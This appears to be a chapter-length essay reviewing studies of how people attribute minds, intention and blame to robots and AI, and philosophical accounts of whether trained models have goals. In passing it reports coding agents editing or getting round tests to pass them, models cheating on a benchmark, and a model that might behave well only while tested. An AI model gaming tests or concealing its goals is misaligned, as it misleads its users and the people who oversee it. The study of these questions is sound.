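The 57 adults mostly made this distinction. They expected the woman to play the first song and the speaker to play the second, whether or not they owned several speakers. The 131 children, aged 3 to 8, showed no clear sign of making it. From about age five, they expected each speaker to stick to what it had heard, as they did with the women. There was only a hint that, among the oldest children, those with several speakers at home answered differently.

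Dietz and colleagues conclude that children initially reason about these devices as they reason about people. Children's answers about the women matched their scores on standard false-belief questions fairly well (a correlation of 0.66). But a child who thought of the speakers as two notebooks, each with a different song written in it, would give the same answer without attributing a belief to either. The children clearly didn't know that the speakers might be connected.

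Which answer is correct also depends on the product. Two conversations with the same chatbot usually share nothing the user typed, unless the company has added a memory feature, so a child who assumed that each conversation had its own "beliefs" would often be right.

### A robot called Drew

Children and adults differ most in what they say AI systems can feel. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom told 116 children aged 4 to 13 about a boy who pushes a character named Drew to the ground or calls him a mean name. They told some children that Drew was another boy, and others that he was a robot or a toy bear. They then repeated the experiment with 156 adults.

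Children rated the robot's agency at 2.19 out of 3, nearly the same as the boy's (2.26), but its experience at 1.75, compared with 2.50 for the boy. Adults rated the robot's agency at 1.79 but its experience at only 0.34, about the same as the toy bear's (0.29). Most adults therefore seem to accept the idea of a machine that plans and remembers but feels nothing. Adults also thought that being pushed or insulted would hurt the robot far less than children thought it would.

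Another experiment, with 148 children aged 5 to 10, suggests that this view develops gradually. Older children saw a bigger gap between the robot and the boy, and the gap grew faster with age for experience than for agency. Children's ratings of experience were also better than their ratings of agency at predicting whether they thought it was okay to mistreat Drew.

Drew's score of 1.75 and Nao's score of 0.83 are hard to compare, although both robots are humanoid and both studies use a scale from 0 to 3. A score of 2 means "a little bit" on Drew's scale but "a medium amount" on Nao's. The Drew stories also gave the robot a boy's name, called it "he" and made it the victim of a bully, whereas the children who saw Nao heard an experimenter explain that it was a robot that speaks and moves by itself. Either difference could explain much of the gap, so the lower score doesn't show that the children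 who saw Nao were more sceptical.

Interacting with a robot may change what people attribute to it. Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, questioned people before and after they interacted with one. Three-year-olds were more likely than five-year-olds and adults to attribute biological properties to the robot, though less so after the interaction. Five-year-olds and adults didn't attribute such properties to it before or after. But after the interaction, five-year-olds rated the robot as more able to perceive things, and adults rated it as slightly more able. Flanagan and colleagues found no relation between children's ratings and their experience with interactive technology, but they had only asked parents which kinds of device a child had used, not how often or for what.

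### A 5% chance of feeling something

Research with adults has moved from robots to chatbots, and most of it is about whether people attribute experience to these systems. In an early study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that most of the Americans they surveyed attributed at least some experience to ChatGPT, and that people who used it more attributed more.

A survey from about the same time appears to contradict this. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers, who were asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience already existed. By subjective experience, the researchers meant having a single viewpoint from which one perceives, feels or otherwise experiences things. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers.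 The averages were higher, at 16% and 12%, because some people in both groups gave much larger figures.

The two results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot feels something is attributing "at least some" experience to it on a scale that starts at zero, but would probably answer no to a yes-or-no question. Reports of her view could make her seem more or less convinced depending on whether they used her probability estimate, her scale rating or her yes-or-no answer.

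Both the public and researchers expected the probability that AI has subjective experience to rise. The public's median estimate was 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100, while researchers' was 25% and 70%. The median probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 25% among the public and 10% among researchers.

The public and the researchers also disagreed about which jobs require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI system would need it to work at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. No more than half of the researchers thought this about any task in the survey. When an AI system writes a good, complex novel, people who hold the public's view can conclude either that it has subjective experience or that writing such a novel doesn't require it.

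None of these forecasts is about intention, so a researcher who answers 1% may still think that an AI agent pursues goals stubbornly. The forecasts also predate the agents of 2026, which can work on a task for hours, so they are a poor guide to what either group thinks today.

### An assistant that sets its own goals

Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the two ideas by describing an invented assistant called Corion to 2,702 Americans across four experiments. In the first experiment, half the participants read that Corion could turn itself on, act independently and change its own goals, and the rest read that it could do none of these things. The first group rated Corion's autonomy at 75 out of 100 and the second group rated it at 12, but this difference mainly shows that participants had read the description.

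They also rated its capacity for experiences such as pain and sensory perception about 30 points higher, even though the description of its autonomy did not mention feelings. Conversely, in the second experiment, participants who read that Corion had sensations and moods rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it had none.

In two further experiments, all participants read about both capacities. Some, for example, read that Corion acted independently and had no feelings. The spillover from one capacity to the other was now much smaller, though it didn't disappear. People can therefore imagine an independent machine that feels nothing if they are told that it feels nothing. Without that information, they tend to assume it has feelings. Readers of a news story about an agent that worked through the night on its own have usually been told only about its autonomy.

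Describing Corion as autonomous made participants see AI as somewhat more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but describing it as sentient did so in only one of three. Both descriptions generally increased moral concern for AI. Describing Corion as autonomous didn't change support for banning advanced AI, while describing it as sentient raised support in one experiment, lowered it in another and left it unchanged in the largest.

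A general "mind" score can hide these differences. This study's score averages items such as "having feelings" and "thinking analytically", so two people could get the same score with nearly opposite answers.

Of the adult studies described here, this one comes closest to measuring perceived intention, because its autonomy scale had participants rate whether Corion can decide its own goals. But autonomy is different from intention. An assistant that books a flight at its user's request may be acting intentionally, in the everyday sense, without having chosen the goal. Corion is also fictional, and participants were accepting what the researchers told them about it, so their answers don't show what they would say about a chatbot they use every day.

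### What people mean by "it knows"

When a phone's map shows the wrong city, its owner may say the phone "thinks" she is in Paris, though she almost certainly doesn't believe it has an opinion. English has few short verbs for what software does with information, so people borrow the ones they use for each other. A survey that counts people who say a chatbot "knows" or "wants" something will include some who mean it literally, some who are using shorthand and some who have never thought about the difference.

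Interviews let people explain themselves. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed newspaper articles and Twitter posts. They found that people mostly argue about where AI falls on a single scale from a tool to something like a coworker.

Several participants struggled to find a word for AI systems. One, asked in 2023 about a chatbot that some people thought was sentient, hesitated to call it an entity and settled on "an early proto-entity". Another said that talk of AI coworkers was marketing and that he still saw AI as a tool. A researcher at a leading AI laboratory described such systems as a jumble of millions of personalities, probably without subjectivity or any overarching goal. Asking him only about consciousness would have left out his view on whether they have goals.

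A participant who had sat on an AI ethics committee said that AI couldn't be an agent of evil when it was "just doing as it was told". He was arguing that whoever gave the order was responsible, so he probably didn't mean literally that the machine had understood the order and decided to obey, as a person would.

The interviewees worked with AI and were interviewed three to five years ago, so the general public in 2026 may talk quite differently. Anthis and colleagues also didn't test whether participants meant their words literally. Still, the interviews suggest that the same person can describe a system in human terms and deny that it has a human kind of mind.

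Children may also be playing when they treat a robot as if it has feelings. Reinecke and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving 151 children four tokens at a time, which they could exchange for a prize or share with a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. A child who is only pretending that the robot has feelings should keep the tokens for the prize. On average, the children gave the robot about as much as they gave the boy, which looks like sincere concern, but some also gave tokens to the rock. They may have cared about the rock, or giving it a token may have been part of the game. An experimenter was also watching, which may have made the children more generous to everyone.

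Asking people for their reasons takes less effort and may work better. In the study of Alexa, Roomba and Nao, two ten-year-olds both said it was wrong to yell at the machine and gave the same answer on the rating scale. One explained that a loud noise might break the microphone sensors, and the other that the robot would feel really sad. Researchers could also ask adults who say that a chatbot wants something why they think so.

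## How people judge intention and blame when AI causes harm

Hardly any of the children who watched a Roomba hurt someone's toe thought it did so on purpose. Adults who hear about a harm also ask whether it was deliberate, because we usually blame people more for what they do on purpose. Experiments on how we judge other people suggest that blame also influences our judgments of intention, and that a bad outcome makes an action look more intentional.

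### The chairman who didn't care

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a short story. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Other people read the same story with "help" instead of "harm".

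The chairman foresees the side effect in both versions and is indifferent to it. Yet 82% of those who read about harm said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said that he helped it intentionally. Philosophers call this asymmetry the *side-effect effect* or Knobe effect.

*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even wider gap. In the harm version, 90.5% called the side effect intentional, and in the help version 92.5% said it was not. The gap varied with gender, migration status and whether someone was a manager, but these comparisons were exploratory.

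*Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, an Iranian study by Rasouli Manesh, found no such asymmetry. Rasouli Manesh wrote eight stories about harm and eight about help, and gave each to 26 university students. If these students had answered like the Germans, about 24 of the 26 readers of a harm story would have called the harm intentional, while about two of the 26 readers of a help story would have called the help intentional. Even a small study would probably have detected a gap that size. Other researchers have found the effect in several languages and populations, so the new stories may explain the result, but it is still a reason not to treat the effect as universal.

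### Why harm looks more intentional

Knobe's own explanation is *moral valence*, the idea that the goodness or badness of an outcome directly affects whether people call it intentional. In a later version, people compare the chairman's attitude with the one they expect from a decent person, who would be reluctant to harm the environment and glad to help it. The chairman's indifference therefore makes him look comparatively willing when he harms the environment, but uninterested when he helps it.

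Others think breaking a norm matters more than causing something bad. The philosopher Richard Holton argued that someone breaks a rule intentionally if they do so knowingly, but follows a rule intentionally only if it guides what they do. A driver who knowingly exceeds the speed limit breaks it intentionally, but a driver stuck in traffic is not obeying it intentionally, even if she knows she is well below it.

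A case that Knobe published in 2007 helps distinguish the two accounts. A businessman in Nazi Germany makes a change that will increase profits, knowing that it will also break a racial law. Readers tended to say that he broke the law intentionally, though they presumably thought breaking it was good. The norm account explains this easily. A defender of moral valence needs a further assumption, for instance that people react automatically to rule-breaking before considering whether the rule deserves respect.

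A third account, *error management*, starts from the cost of being wrong. Someone who wants to minimise that cost should call a harm intentional if

p > F / (F + M)

Here *p* is the probability that it was intentional, *F* is how bad a false accusation would be, and *M* is how bad it would be to miss a deliberate harm. If missing one is four times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. For help, suppose both mistakes are equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5. An observer who puts the probability at 0.3 in both cases will then call the harm intentional but not the help. The same reasoning applies to the rustle in the grass that might be a lion. But it fits the chairman rather poorly, because readers already know exactly what he foresaw and wanted, so they have little to be uncertain about.

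Another possible explanation is that people say the chairman acted intentionally only because denying it would sound like an excuse. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements about him. One was that he harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and deserved blame. Anyone who only wanted to condemn him could have chosen that statement, but just 21% ranked it first. About 52% preferred the statement that he deserved blame and had acted intentionally.

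### A robot in the chairman's place

These accounts make different predictions about machines. If the effect depends on breaking norms, for example, it should disappear for a reader who thinks norms apply only to people. *You Did That on Purpose!* describes an experiment that compared a human, a humanoid robot and an android (a robot that closely imitates a person's appearance). The side-effect effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid.

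They conclude that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more humanlike. However, none of the existing explanations they tested statistically accounted for the android result. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect holds for chatbots, which have no body but talk far more like people than most robots do.

### An AI that robs a bank

Other researchers ask directly who caused a harm and who deserves the blame, without asking about intention. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments in which British and American participants read a story about an AI system that hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged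 how likely the losses would have been without that party.

In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user, Henry Brown, who asks the system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention a bank, and the AI decides on its own that hacking is the best way. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause than Henry (80.4 against 42.2), more blameworthy (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee the losses (67.9 against 38.1). They thought the losses would have been unlikely without the AI (16.1) and somewhat more likely without Henry (38.3).

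This may be because the AI acted last, because it broke the law when Henry had not, or because it chose the crime. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 26% referred to intent or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking norms. The next three experiments varied who chose what. The table gives average ratings for causality, then blame.

| What happened | Human user | AI | Developer |
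|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 / 87 | 62 / 47 | – |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 / 50 | 80 / 74 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 / 49 | 78 / 73 | – |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 / 87 | 56 / 57 | – |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 93 / 94 | 27 / 26 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning | 86 / 88 | 54 / 49 | 78 / 78 |
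| User asks for money, developer had not tested properly | 38 / 36 | 73 / 68 | about 82 / 82 |

When Henry orders the hack, he gets most of the blame, even though the AI carries it out. So the agent that acts last doesn't always get the most blame. In an earlier study by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, in which both agents were human, readers generally thought that the person who carried out a harmful order was the actual cause of the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse.

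Giving the AI still more freedom made no detectable difference. In the third version, the AI wants power and decides for itself to raise money, yet its ratings and Henry's are almost the same as when Henry asked for money. Henry's ratings are odd, because in this version he only tells the AI that he has political plans and wants to fund a campaign, which hardly seems blameworthy. Some participants may have given a middling score to anyone who appeared in the story, so the differences between versions are more informative than the scores themselves.

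When the stories reverse the roles of human and AI, people blame the human more for the same act. A human who independently chooses to hack the bank gets a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI. When one party orders the hack and the other carries it out, a human in either role gets more blame than an AI in the same role. These comparisons are between separate groups of participants, and the group given the reversed stories was about seven years older on average, but the differences are large.

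### What happens when there is a developer

The developer in these stories is at fault in one of two ways. In one story, it learns before release that the AI can identify banking systems and suggest attacks on them, but releases the AI anyway to beat its competitors. This developer resembles Knobe's chairman, except that the chairman was told that harm was certain and the developer knows only of a risk. In the other story, the developer hasn't run adequate security tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both stories.

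When the AI chooses the hack, adding a negligent developer to the story lowers the blame given to Henry, the user, from 50 to 36. The AI's blame falls only from 74 to 68, and Carro and Lagnado describe judgments of the AI as largely unaffected. The drop in Henry's blame is more surprising because the new story also makes him at fault for going grocery shopping and leaving the AI unsupervised. When Henry orders the hack himself, adding the developer does not reduce his blame.

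The developer's score of about 82 is less certain than the others because the published results paragraph for this experiment mistakenly repeats the one for the next experiment. The general finding is still relevant to the *responsibility gap*, the worry that nobody can properly be held responsible for what an autonomous machine does. These participants readily blamed a human, even when they also blamed the machine. However, they rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI without blaming the developer any less.

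The story in the last experiment leaves out the developer and divides the AI into a language model that plans the hack and an "agentic tool" that carries it out. When the AI chooses the crime, dividing it this way lowers the user's blame from 50 to 28, though his actions are the same. The language model's blame is 70 and the tool's is 79. A company that describes an accident by listing all the components of its system may therefore make the user look less responsible, intentionally or not.

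### When a robot gets lucky

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared a machine with a person and a company in the same role. Its 513 American participants read about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version of the story, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. The season was either dry, and many people became ill, or rainy, which diluted the fertiliser, and nobody did.

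Knowledge mattered far more than anything else. Participants judged the action wrong only if Jarvis knew about the pollution, and it made little difference whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. But when people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than a robot that had done the same thing when the weather prevented any illness. People usually get more blame for worse outcomes, so Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*.

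They suggest that when someone gets hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible, and so blame the robot less. When nobody gets hurt, people have less reason to look. Another possibility is that people blame in order to change behaviour, and after a serious harm they may want to change the behaviour of the person behind the robot. The experiment didn't ask participants about anyone behind the robot, so it can't test either explanation.

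The effect is also fragile. The difference between the harmful and the lucky robot only just reached the usual threshold for significance when the robot knew about the pollution, and just missed it when the robot did not. Other results point the other way. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes a study in which 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for an accident, especially if the victim died. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), participants were told about a hospital's AI system that classed a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. Participants blamed the system slightly more if she died than if a doctor eventually treated her.

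The AI gets more blame than a human in the bank experiment and less in the potato experiment, but the humans played different roles. Henry only asked for money, while the human Jarvis did exactly what the robot did. Carro and Lagnado also found that people blamed an AI less than a human who chose the same hack. The self-driving car is an exception, perhaps because people expect a machine to drive more safely than they do.

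### "It only did what it was programmed to do"

The hospital story comes from one of three studies by Lima and colleagues, which had 1,153 participants in total. In another, an AI system rejects a woman's job application. Participants blamed the developer and the company using the system more when it gave her sex as the reason than when it gave no reason, but they didn't blame the system itself more. They seem to have attributed the discrimination to the people responsible for the system.

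Participants also explained their ratings in writing. In the job study, 44% mentioned the developer or the company when explaining how much they blamed the AI, and these people blamed it less than the others did. The pattern was stronger in the hospital study. Some wrote that the system was limited by its programming, which is a form of the maker-based explanation discussed earlier.

These results don't establish that thinking about programming lowers blame. People gave their ratings before their reasons, so some may have been justifying a judgment they had already made. The researchers also sorted the answers by searching for words such as "company", which can't distinguish someone who excuses the AI from someone who blames both the AI and the company. They tried to change how autonomous the system seemed but failed, so they could not test the cause directly.

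Researchers can also test this by changing how a story describes the machine. For *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor had 122 students read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version encouraged readers to explain the chatbot's behavior by its intentions, describing what Dr. A.I. "tried" to do and "knew", and saying that it "made an error". The other drew attention to its design, describing a company that created the system and advice that the system generated.

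The wording made almost no difference to the AI's average responsibility rating, which was 50 out of 100 in the first version and 49 in the second. A more detailed analysis found that the wording raised the ratings among students with little experience of AI. This evidence was not very strong (p = 0.032), and most of the students had little experience, which leaves few others to compare them with. Experience itself was more clearly related to the ratings. The least experienced quarter of students gave the AI an average of 60, compared with 34 from the most experienced quarter.

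Making the AI seem more human may have a bigger effect. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports an experiment on cases such as racist labelling of photos, in which the researcher sometimes gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who saw a more humanlike mind in the AI tended to blame it more, and when they had to divide the blame, they gave less to the company. Part of that reduction is arithmetic, because when blame is divided, more for one party leaves less for the rest. In the bank stories, where each party's blame was rated on its own scale, people who blamed the AI heavily still blamed the developer.

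### One AI and all the others

If an AI behaves badly, people may also start to expect worse of other AIs. Manoli and colleagues tested this with a story about an assistant called Ezal, described as either a human or an AI. In one version, Ezal deliberately downloads malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, and coworkers suffer for it. In a neutral version, Ezal installs ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. The 684 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to act immorally.

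Reading about the bad AI instead of the neutral one raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. Reading about the bad human instead of the neutral one hardly changed the rating for all humans (4.15 versus 4.05). Reading about the bad AI also made people less inclined to think AIs deserve moral concern. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much more alike than humans are. Someone who believes all AIs share an inner nature would reason in the same way, because they would take one bad AI to show what the rest are like.

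"Double standard" may be too strong a term for this. Even after reading about the bad AI, people rated AIs as less likely to act immorally than humans. They also know thousands of humans and perhaps a handful of AI systems, so it makes sense for a single example to change their view of AIs more. The first experiment asked about narrower groups, and in it one bad human assistant lowered people's opinion of human assistants about as much as one bad chatbot lowered their opinion of chatbots.

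Whether it is reasonable to generalise from one AI to another depends on what they have in common. Two products that run on the same weights may well be more likely to share a fault than two employees would be. But different companies' models cheated in different ways on ImpossibleBench, so one model's behaviour may be poor evidence about another's.

### Blaming something without thinking that it has a mind

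When a car crashes because its brakes fail, we may blame the brakes and mean only that they caused the crash. We blame a plumber for a leak because she did the job badly, whatever she intended, and a friend who lies to us because of how he treated us. Lima and colleagues deliberately let participants decide what "blame" meant, so a high score for an AI can reflect any of these meanings.

Some of the results fit the thinner meanings better. In the bank story with two components, the language model did the planning, but people gave more blame to the tool that followed its directions, which would be strange if they were looking for the part with the most developed mind. Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed the company about as much as the employee, though few can have thought that a company feels guilt. In a study of driving assistants described in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*,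 people's judgments of responsibility did not depend on whether the assistant spoke or just made the steering wheel vibrate.

People are still willing to use mental words for a machine they blame. Stuart and Kneer let participants choose whether to say that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), was aware of it, or merely had information about it. Participants were no more likely to choose the cautious wordings when Jarvis was a robot than when Jarvis was a human. But the story had said that Jarvis knew, so they may have been repeating what they had read. On average, however, participants disagreed that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, whether Jarvis was a robot or a human.

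Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to blame a machine morally. According to Lima and colleagues, some argue that it doesn't, because a machine can't understand what it means to harm someone. Others see blame as a social practice that can serve a purpose, such as showing that we take a norm seriously, even if its target understands nothing. Altehenger and Menges ask whether we should extend our practice of blaming to an AI system that counts as an intentional agent only in a minimal sense.

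Most people who blame an AI system don't need to answer that question first. The owner of the delivery business can blame the coding agent for the wrong dates and stop using it without thinking that it ought to feel guilty. She can also blame the developer for rewarding edited tests, and herself for not checking the result.

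## When it is correct to say that a trained model has goals

If the owner of the delivery business keeps her coding agent, she has to predict what it will do, and knowing whether it has goals would help. People can be right that something has goals, even though they attribute goals very readily and often on thin evidence.

Whether the agent had a goal depends partly on what a goal is, and philosophers disagree about that. We can still separate this question from the question of consciousness. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) asks only whether language models have the beliefs, desires and intentions that people mention in everyday explanations, and leaves open whether the models feel anything.

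### "It only predicts the next word"

*Deflationists* think we shouldn't take talk of a model's beliefs and goals literally. A woman who tells her neighbour that it's raining intends him to believe it. On the deflationist view, a model that produces the same sentence has no such intention, because it is only continuing a text in a likely way. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, whom Shevlin quotes, says that a language model is just a statistical algorithm and "does not think or consider". Melanie Mitchell, another computer scientist, has argued that the metaphors people use for AI affect how they test, trust and regulate it. Mental words could therefore mislead even people who mean them loosely.

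The fact that a model predicts the next word doesn't show that it only does that. The neuroscientist David Marr showed that we can describe one system at several levels, such as what it does, the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry them out. A complete description at one level doesn't make the others false. If a full account of next-word prediction ruled out beliefs in a model, a full account of neurons would rule them out in people.

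A better deflationist argument is that training on human text already explains why a model outputs "I want to help you", so a real want that matched those words would be a coincidence. Models' statements about themselves are also sometimes false. In one Anthropic trial, a version of Claude running a vending machine business announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But this argument only undermines models' statements about themselves as evidence of goals, and doesn't explain away what an agent does over a long task.

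Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating a chatbot's behaviour as role play. We can then use words like "wants" to predict what the character will do, as we would with a character in a novel, without believing that anyone really has those wants. This account fits the blazer well, because the blazer belongs to the character. Shanahan and colleagues are cautious about what underlies the role, but others could go further and say that nothing does.

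The strongest reply to that view is that a role normally has an actor. A stage villain sounds angry because an actor intends him to. If nobody behind the chatbot has any intentions, it's unclear why predictions based on the character's goals work so well. Shanahan and colleagues recognise this problem, and the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman discuss it.

A deflationist can answer by comparing a trained model to the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which several players add to a story while seeing only a fragment of what came before. The story usually makes sense, although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits a model straight after pre-training better than a modern assistant, which keeps a stable persona while it searches the web, takes in new information and cooperates with other agents. He is right that something must keep the character's goals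 steady, but it might just be the weights rather than a second mind with goals of its own.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has a desire if attributing one to it is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. The best-known of them, Dennett, argued in his later work that the intentional stance works because it picks out "real patterns" that someone looking only at the physics would miss. Someone who assumed that a coding agent was trying to pass its tests could have predicted that it might get round read-only test files, which nobody could have predicted by reading billions of weights.

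Other researchers have turned this idea into a measurement. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that scores a system by how well the best guess about what it is trying to maximise predicts its behaviour.

Critics often complain that this view is too generous because it implies that a chess computer has desires, a consequence Dennett accepted. Shevlin prefers to treat belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states and how much emotion accompanies it. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, while a language model's cover almost every subject and can combine in new ways. However, the model loses most of what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends.

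A more serious problem is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. We explain an action by a belief and a desire together, so we need to know one to work out the other. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), but we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that her parcel will arrive on Tuesday, when it will arrive on Thursday. If the chatbot knows the right date, it seems to want to keep her happy, but if it believes the wrong one, it may just want to inform her.

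A purely conversational model's actions are also hard to separate from its statements. If a man says he isn't hungry and then eats three sandwiches, we conclude that he was hungry. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only its two statements as evidence. Agents that use tools are easier to judge in this respect, because we can compare what they say with the files they change.

### Causes inside the system

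*Realists* think that having goals takes more than fitting a useful pattern. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are representations inside the head that cause behaviour. He also held that their parts can be recombined, so anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.

The best argument for looking inside a model is that very different causes can produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but few people would say that it believed anything. This matters for safety because a model that shares its developers' goals could get the same test results as one that behaves well only when doing so serves some other goal. Arghal and colleagues give this as one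 reason to examine a model's internals.

But Fodor's requirements might describe how humans have goals rather than what every goal requires. Shevlin asks us to imagine meeting aliens who have cities and art but whose biology is nothing like ours. We could hardly make sense of what they did without attributing beliefs and desires to them, whatever was in their heads. Similarly, he points out that the light-sensitive cells of insects and vertebrates respond to light with opposite electrical changes, yet both kinds of animal see. So a realist could stop requiring a humanlike mechanism and require only that something inside the model represents an outcome and guides behaviour towards it.

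The dispute is also partly about how much the word "goal" implies. Shevlin calls a mental concept *deep* if it applies only to things with a particular mechanism, and *shallow* if it depends mainly on what a thing does. Nausea is deep, so a program without a body probably can't have it. Wanting something is shallower. Freire and colleagues, who are generally sceptical about AI minds, use the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals people have specified, with some independence but without humanlike intentions. They could disagree with an interpretationist about what having a goal involves, yet expect exactly the same behaviour from a coding agent.

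### Four tests for a goal

People who disagree about what a goal is can still agree on what to check when, for example, somebody claims that a coding agent has the goal of making the test suite pass.

A researcher can test whether a model has a goal by rewording its instructions. The goal should persist if the task stays the same, but many experiments change the task as well. For example, GPT-5 cheated less under the strictest instructions that Zhong and colleagues gave it, but those instructions also gave it the new option of stopping to report a flawed test, so the drop in cheating doesn't show that its goal depended on the wording.

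She can also put the agent in a different situation. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) mentions the *Sphex* wasp, which seems to check for predators before it enters its nest, though experiments suggest that it is following a rigid routine. An agent that edits test files only in the kind of project it was trained on may be following a similar routine.

Another test is to block the agent's usual route and see whether it finds a different one. If it doesn't, it may still have the goal but lack the skill, so the tester needs separate evidence that the agent can take the other route.

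Finally, researchers can alter the model's internal activity. If a pattern of activity represents the goal, changing it should change what the model aims at without changing its skills. Any large enough change will damage a model, so researchers also need to compare the result with that of a random change of the same size.

An agent that passes the first three tests has a goal by the interpretationist's standard, at least in situations like those tested. A realist will also want it to pass the fourth. A deflationist can still say that the goal belongs to a character, but must predict the same behaviour as the interpretationist and the realist.

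### A maze and a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tried versions of these tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They drew mazes in text, told the model to reach a goal square and let it move one square at a time. They rotated or reflected the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal, instead of rewording the task. These changes alter the picture but not the difficulty, and none made a significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It chose worse moves as the mazes got bigger and had more walls, which looks like limited skill.

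With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often in those mazes than in identical ones without a key (71% against 76%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, the gap could be chance.

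The model may be drawn to keys, perhaps because they usually matter in the games people write about. Or it may want only to reach the goal square and wrongly expect to need the key, since the system prompt explains what keys are for. Its moves alone don't show which is true, just as the wrong delivery date didn't show what the chatbot wanted.

Arghal and colleagues also used *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. The map helps to interpret the model's errors, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may make sense on the rough map.

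A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Someone could learn to tell the time from the shadow of a parked car, even though the car doesn't use its shadow.

### Changing the plan

To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and check whether the model's behavior changes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), while Claude 3.5 Haiku was writing a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit", and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, the line ended in "green".

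The model also changed the earlier words so that they led up to the new ending. A representation of the planned ending therefore helped cause the words leading to it, which is very close to what a realist asks for. But the goal was to finish one line of verse, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a model has aims that last for hours or carry over from one task to another.

Nadaf's experiment with reckless and cautious speakers comes closer to showing something lasting, because adding the reckless directions to the model changed its answers on unrelated subjects. However, recklessness is more a manner of acting than an outcome to aim for. The evidence that a model has goals would be much stronger if researchers could change what a capable agent pursues over a whole day without making it less capable.

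### Washoe, Nim and AI scheming

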